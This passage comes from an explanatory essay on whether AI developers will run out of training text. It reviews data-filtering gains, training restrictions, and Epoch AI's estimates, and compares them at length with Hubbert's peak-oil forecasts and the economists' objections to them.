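Developers can also train a better model from the same web by choosing better pages. Patel and Han (2026) measured this effect in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took an open training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, made of pages that a trained classifier had picked as useful from a far larger crawl. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

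At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer datasets cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, since adding the effect of the dataset to that of the recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

A compute-optimal run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, so even the 2019 dataset was large enough. The factor of 12 therefore comes almost entirely from better text rather than more text. Under the compute-optimal rule, a run that needs 12 times less compute also needs about 3.5 times less text for the same performance. That would make the stock of text last considerably longer if developers kept performance the same, but they have generally used such gains to build better models.

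Patel and Han doubt that the result carries over to large models. GPT-6 Astra used perhaps a hundred million times as much compute as their biggest runs. They argue that poor text harms small models because they have little capacity, but that a large model may do better training on nearly all the available text, since strict filtering would force it to make dozens of passes over what was left. Mohri and colleagues likewise found that larger models need less filtering. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They consider whether it can extend a dataset a crucial open question, because the main source of progress would stall if it could not.

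### Closed platforms, training bans and scarce languages

While these methods reduced the need for new text, some of the existing supply became harder to use. Stan reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) that Chinese publishers have begun to ban AI training on their work, and that WeChat and Douyin, two of the country's largest platforms, don't share their data with outside developers. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, health care and finance.

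Applying the Chinese share of web content to Epoch's 2024 estimate gives a raw stock of about 6.6 trillion tokens. After filtering, and counting the gain from training on the same text more than once, about 5 trillion would remain, a seventh of Qwen3's dataset. This estimate is crude, because a share of web content may not equal a share of text, and closed platforms hold a great deal more. Still, a developer training only on open Chinese web pages would have run out before the 2024 paper appeared. Chinese companies avoid this limit by also training on other languages, which helps with general ability but presumably less with Chinese history, law or slang.

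For the world as a whole, restrictions have less effect on the date when text runs out, again because demand grows exponentially. Losing a tenth of the stock would bring that date forward by about six weeks, and losing half would bring it forward by less than ten months. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that copyright would probably not reduce the total much, because individual writers would struggle to prove that a company had used their work, and large publishers could sell licences, as The Atlantic, Time and Vox Media had done with OpenAI. It expected the loss to be mainly books and reputable news, which are worth more per token than most of the web.

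People also write a smaller share of new text than they used to. Parekh cites a Graphite study of Common Crawl that found AI-written articles began to outnumber human-written ones among new English web articles in late 2024, before their share levelled off. Epoch AI had expected the indexed web to grow by 50% by 2030. If half of that growth is machine-written and useless for training, developers would be training on all the available text about two and a half months sooner.

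### Epoch's later estimates

Two months after the 2024 revision, Epoch AI extended its estimate from public text to all the data a model might learn from. It estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. The low end equals the revision's estimate for text alone. Most of the addition comes from images and video. About 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, at 22 tokens per image or second, add some 400 trillion tokens before any filtering or repetition. Audio adds 50 to 100 trillion.

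The high end requires several generous assumptions to hold at once. The web would have to contain 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, and that total would have to double by 2030. Developers would then have to keep a fifth of it and train on that fifth ten times. Even so, growth of 2.4 times a year would cover the fiftyfold range from the low end to the high end in only four and a half years.

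Epoch AI concluded that electric power would probably limit training first, followed by the supply of chips, and that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Under the compute-optimal rule, such a run needs about 820 trillion tokens, twice the effective stock of text. Epoch AI's expectation that data would not be the first limit therefore already depended on images and video being useful, or on the stock of text being well above the central estimate.

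By September 2025, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI judged that finding enough data might be hard but "should be surmountable". It still thought that the largest training runs could use all public human text before 2030, especially with overtraining, and it raised its estimate of past dataset growth to 2.7 times a year. But it had become more confident in substitutes for that text. It had left synthetic data out of its 2024 range, and now thought that either synthetic data or images and video would be enough to keep scaling until 2030. The case for synthetic data has since grown stronger, with developers such as Upstage using trillions of tokens of it. The case for images and video is weaker, because models at the time of the report were worse than people at answering simple questions about pictures, and Epoch AI was unsure whether developers would keep adding such data once their models could process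 images and sound well enough.

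## Peak-oil forecasts and how far the comparison holds

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that AI had reached "peak data". According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that it was not growing because "we have but one internet". He expected progress to come from AI agents and synthetic data instead. Six months earlier, *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster* (O'Brien, 2024) had reported Besiroglu's gold-rush comparison. In the same article Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found it "kind of amazing" that people were having "natural resource conversations" about human writing.

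Taken literally, Sutskever's remark was premature. Four months later, Meta and Alibaba released models trained on at least twice as many tokens as Llama 3. Geologists have made similar forecasts about oil since the 1950s, and most of the dates they predicted have passed.

### Hubbert's method

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented his forecast at a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in March 1956. In *M. King Hubbert*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Manga (2023) credits him with introducing the concept of peak oil that year.

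*Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956) first argues that oil production could not keep growing at its historical rate. US crude production had risen by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, a rate that would have multiplied it a thousandfold in less than 90 years. Output of a finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. On a graph of yearly output against time, the area under the curve equals all the oil that a region ever produces, its ultimate recovery. An estimate of ultimate recovery therefore fixes the area under the curve but not its shape, and Hubbert drew his curves to enclose the estimated area.

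The usual mathematical version of the method is the logistic model. If Q is the oil produced so far, U is ultimate recovery and r is the early growth rate, yearly output is

P = rQ(1 − Q/U)

Output is highest when Q is half of U, so production peaks when half the oil is gone. The number of years until the peak is

T = (1/r) × ln(U/Q − 1)

By the start of 1956 the United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels of oil. Hubbert estimated that it would eventually produce 150 billion in total, which put the peak at about 1965. When he raised the estimate by 50 billion barrels, the equivalent of eight East Texas oil fields, the peak moved only to about 1970. The logistic formula with growth of 7.9% a year gives almost the same dates, early 1964 for 150 billion barrels and the summer of 1969 for 200 billion.

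US production did peak in 1970. Hubbert owes his reputation to that date, but he got it from the figure he had included in case his own estimate was too low. Later accounts tend to leave out his 1965 forecast. *Peak oil 20 years later* (2018), for example, mentions only the forecast of a peak around 1970.

US oil production declined after 1970, with interruptions, until 2008. By then companies had learned to produce oil from shale by drilling horizontally and cracking the rock with high-pressure fluid. Output passed the 1970 record of 9.6 million barrels a day in 2018 and averaged about 13.2 million in 2024. Hubbert had counted only oil that was "producible by methods now in use", and he expected better methods mainly to slow the decline after the peak. But he knew that a region could peak twice. His paper includes the production curve for Illinois, where output fell for about 25 years after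 a first burst of discoveries. Companies then began to search with seismographs, and in 1940 production reached a second peak, considerably higher than the first.

### The world forecasts

Hubbert estimated that the world would ultimately recover 1,250 billion barrels of oil. He assumed that output would rise to about two and a half times its 1956 level, which put the peak at about 2000. His estimate of the total was much too low. The industry had produced just over 800 billion barrels by the end of 1997, and even if output had stayed at that year's rate of 23.6 billion barrels a year, the total would have passed 1,250 billion in early 2017.

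*Peak oil 20 years later* recounts how the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère re-examined Hubbert's model in Scientific American in March 1998. They forecast production of conventional oil, which flows readily from ordinary wells. Using records of about 18,000 oil fields, they estimated that known fields still held 850 billion barrels and that explorers would find another 150 billion. With the 800 billion already produced, the total that would ever be recovered came to 1,800 billion. They expected cumulative production to reach half of that, 900 billion, in about four years, and forecast that output would begin to decline before 2010.

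They also argued that a larger estimate would not change the date much, and cited two other forecasts. Craig Bond Hatfield of the University of Toledo had used an estimate of 1,550 billion barrels remaining. John Edwards of the University of Colorado had used 2,036 billion, though he saw only a 5% chance that so much remained. The middle column below shows when production would reach the halfway point if it grew by 2% a year from the end of 1997, roughly as fast as demand was then rising.

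| Conventional oil remaining, billions of barrels | Halfway point | Published forecast of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (Campbell and Laherrère) | early 2002 | before 2010 |
| 1,550 (Hatfield) | late 2011 | by about 2013 |
| 2,036 (Edwards) | early 2019 | 2020 |

Campbell and Laherrère seem to have been right about when conventional oil would peak. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2018 that conventional crude had peaked in 2008 at 69.5 million barrels a day. Output had since fallen by about 2.5 million barrels a day, or 4%. But such a small fall suggests that their estimate of how much conventional oil would ever be recovered, 1,800 billion barrels, was too low. At the 1997 rate, the world would have used 71% of that amount by the end of 2017, and a logistic curve puts production 17% below its peak at that point.

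Campbell and Laherrère's forecast for all oil failed. The caption to a chart of conventional and unconventional oil in their 1998 article put a lasting decline less than ten years away. World supply in 2025 was about 106 million barrels a day, or 39 billion a year. This figure is inferred from the IEA's forecast, reported in Xinhua's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand forecast amid Hormuz disruption* (2026), that supply would fall by 4.3 million barrels a day in 2026, to 102 million. The US Energy Information Administration's forecast that demand would reach about 40 billion barrels a year by 2020 was closer, though Campbell and Laherrère thought this kind of forecast relied on misleading reserve figures.

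They allowed for 700 billion barrels of unconventional oil over 60 years, an average of 32 million barrels a day, but doubted that the industry could find the time and money to expand production quickly enough.

### The economists' objection

Morris Adelman, an economist at MIT, rejected the idea of a fixed ultimate recovery. He argued that the amount of oil in the ground is unknown and does not matter, because companies will stop producing when the next barrel costs more to extract than it sells for. He saw reserves as an inventory that companies replenish by investing. When prices rise or technology lowers costs, companies can profitably look for more oil and extract more from known fields, so reserves can grow even while people use oil. In his view, ultimate recovery depends on future prices and technology, so a forecaster cannot know it in advance.

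The history of reserves supports him. Hubbert put the world's proved reserves at about 250 billion barrels in 1956. By the start of 1998 the oil industry was reporting 1,020 billion, although it had extracted roughly 700 billion in between. Hubbert reached his own estimate of ultimate recovery by raising a geologist's figure of about 1,000 billion barrels, mainly because the estimate for the Middle East had grown from 155 billion to 375 billion within a few years.

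Campbell and Laherrère replied that much of the later growth in reserves came from revised figures rather than newly found oil. In the late 1980s six members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, raised their stated reserves by 42% to 197% without major discoveries to match. Larger reserves entitled them to export more. Many other increases were corrections to the estimated size of old fields. When Campbell and Laherrère assigned each correction to the year the field was found, discoveries peaked in the early 1960s. In the 1990s companies found about 7 billion barrels a year, less than a third of what they produced.

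Some regions also peaked and did not recover. The two geologists expected British and Norwegian production to peak around the turn of the millennium, and Britain's peaked in 1999 and Norway's in 2001. High prices over the next decade should have encouraged the investment that Adelman described, but neither country's output returned to its peak.

Substitutes for conventional oil were also more expensive. To get oil from tar sands, companies usually strip-mine them or pump steam underground to make the oil flow. The heavy oil of Venezuela's Orinoco belt contains sulphur and metals that refiners must remove. Oil sold for about $13 a barrel in 1998 and for more than $100 during part of 2008, and the shale boom followed. Adelman was right that total supply could keep growing, but much of the growth came from oil that would not have been worth producing at 1998 prices.

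### What text and oil have in common

Hubbert and Epoch each based their best-known date on a narrow category of the resource, though both also described a larger stock. Hubbert left out 1,000 billion barrels in US oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated, and perhaps 800 billion in the world's tar sands, which together exceeded his estimate for all the world's crude. Epoch's 2022 forecast counted high-quality text, which it put at 9 trillion words, and left out low-quality text, which it put at 70 trillion or more.

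Better extraction methods then made some of the excluded material usable. Fracturing released oil from shale, and automatic filtering produced web text that Penedo and colleagues found at least as good as curated text for training small models. The geologists' point about expensive substitutes applies less to filtered web text, since filtering costs little compared with training a model. It applies better to synthetic data, which Epoch estimated in 2024 would roughly double the compute a developer needs.

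A larger estimate of the stock also delays the forecast date only modestly, though the effect is greater for oil than for text. Raising the US estimate by a third delayed Hubbert's peak by five years. Doubling the world's remaining oil delays the halfway point in the table by 17 years, whereas thirty times more text delayed Epoch's median by only four. The difference arises because oil demand was growing by about 2% a year, while the largest datasets were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The growth rate of demand is therefore the most important estimate in a text forecast, whereas an oil forecast depends most on the amount in the ground.

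### What makes text different

Hubbert could assume a fixed supply of oil because new oil takes millions of years to form. Each barrel can be burned only once, whereas training on a web page doesn't use it up, and any number of developers can train on it at the same time. If ten companies each train on the same 36 trillion tokens, they have used 36 trillion tokens in total. Epoch therefore compared the stock with the largest single dataset, while peak-oil forecasts add up everything the industry has produced. Besiroglu's comparison with gold is slightly better, since gold also survives being used, but only one miner can own a given nugget.

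Training on text does not use it up, so dataset size would not fall the way oil output does after a peak. Once developers were using all the text, dataset size would reach a ceiling and then rise slowly. The halfway rule has no equivalent either, because using half of the text does not make the other half harder to collect, although developers tend to take the best pages first, so the second half may be less useful. The closest equivalent to depletion occurs when a single model is trained repeatedly on the same text, because each further pass improves the model less.

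Most of the text also had no price. In Adelman's account, scarcity raises the price, which encourages people to produce more and use less. Developers copied much of their training text from the web without paying, so no rising price signaled a shortage or rewarded people for writing more. Paid agreements, such as those with Reddit and news publishers, cover only a small part of the supply.

A market price would probably not have produced enough text anyway. Epoch judged in its 2024 paper that paying people to write training text "is unlikely to be an economical way" to improve models, as O'Brien reported. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 29 trillion words. At one cent a word, far less than professional writers usually earn, that much new text would cost about $290 billion. In late 2025 the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* put that year's worldwide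 investment in data centres at $580 billion, about twice as much.

The price of compute, however, can partly substitute for the missing price of text. A developer who is short of text gets less improvement from each extra dollar of compute, so it becomes worthwhile to spend some of that money on licences, better filters or synthetic data. The cost of compute therefore gives developers an incentive to find more text, and a weaker form of Adelman's argument still holds.

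Owners of text can withdraw access to it, and O'Brien notes that some have tried, often after AI companies had already taken it. Owners of oil can also withhold it while plenty remains. When prices jumped in 1973, the world had used only about an eighth of its conventional oil, by many experts' estimates. The five Middle Eastern members of OPEC could raise prices because they controlled 36% of the market. War can also cut oil production when reserves are not running out. In July 2026, with war closing the Strait of Hormuz, Gulf production was 8.3 million barrels a day below its pre-war level, according to Xinhua.

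The effects differ because refineries need new oil every day, while a developer with a copy of the web can keep training on it after site owners restrict access. Unless a court orders companies to delete their copies, restrictions mostly keep out newcomers and stop established developers from adding recent writing.

### Falling demand

Oil use could also decline while plenty remains in the ground. The IEA's 2025 outlook presents several scenarios, none of which the agency calls a forecast. In its Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have formally proposed, electric cars make up more than half of new car sales by 2035. Oil demand levels off at 102 million barrels a day around 2030 and then slowly declines. In the Current Policies Scenario, which includes only measures already in place, aviation, trucks and the chemical industry raise demand to 113 million barrels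 a day by 2050.

Forecasts of when oil demand will peak have also changed. In the IEA's 2024 outlook, demand peaked before 2030 in all three scenarios, but a year later the agency brought back a scenario without a peak, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). OPEC expected demand to reach 123 million barrels a day by mid-century.

The main scenarios changed little in the IEA's 2026 outlook, according to Evans (2026) in Carbon Brief, but the agency added a case in which countries respond to the Hormuz crisis by moving away from oil and gas faster. In that case, the Iran war could cut global oil demand by over 4% by 2035, the Jerusalem Post reports. In Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID*, Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution says that the crisis will probably hasten a long-term decline in demand. The drop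 in 2026 is weak evidence of such a decline, because high prices and lost supply caused much of it. The IEA expected demand to fall by 1.6 million barrels a day in 2026 and rise by 2.4 million in 2027, according to Xinhua.

If world oil production peaks around 2030, the production curve alone will not be enough to tell whether geology or electric cars caused the peak. The plateau in disclosed training datasets is easier to interpret. The largest dataset has 36 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the effective stock that Epoch estimated, so a worldwide shortage of text is unlikely to be the cause. The developers who publish their figures may have had too little compute to train on more text, or may have found reinforcement learning and synthetic data a better use of their compute.

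Falling demand could therefore keep training datasets smaller than the stock of available text for years, but it would probably not shrink them much. Models trained with reinforcement learning still need text, whereas electric cars don't need petrol. Developers who already hold tens of trillions of tokens have little reason to use fewer, unless they find through filtering that some of the text is not worth the compute.
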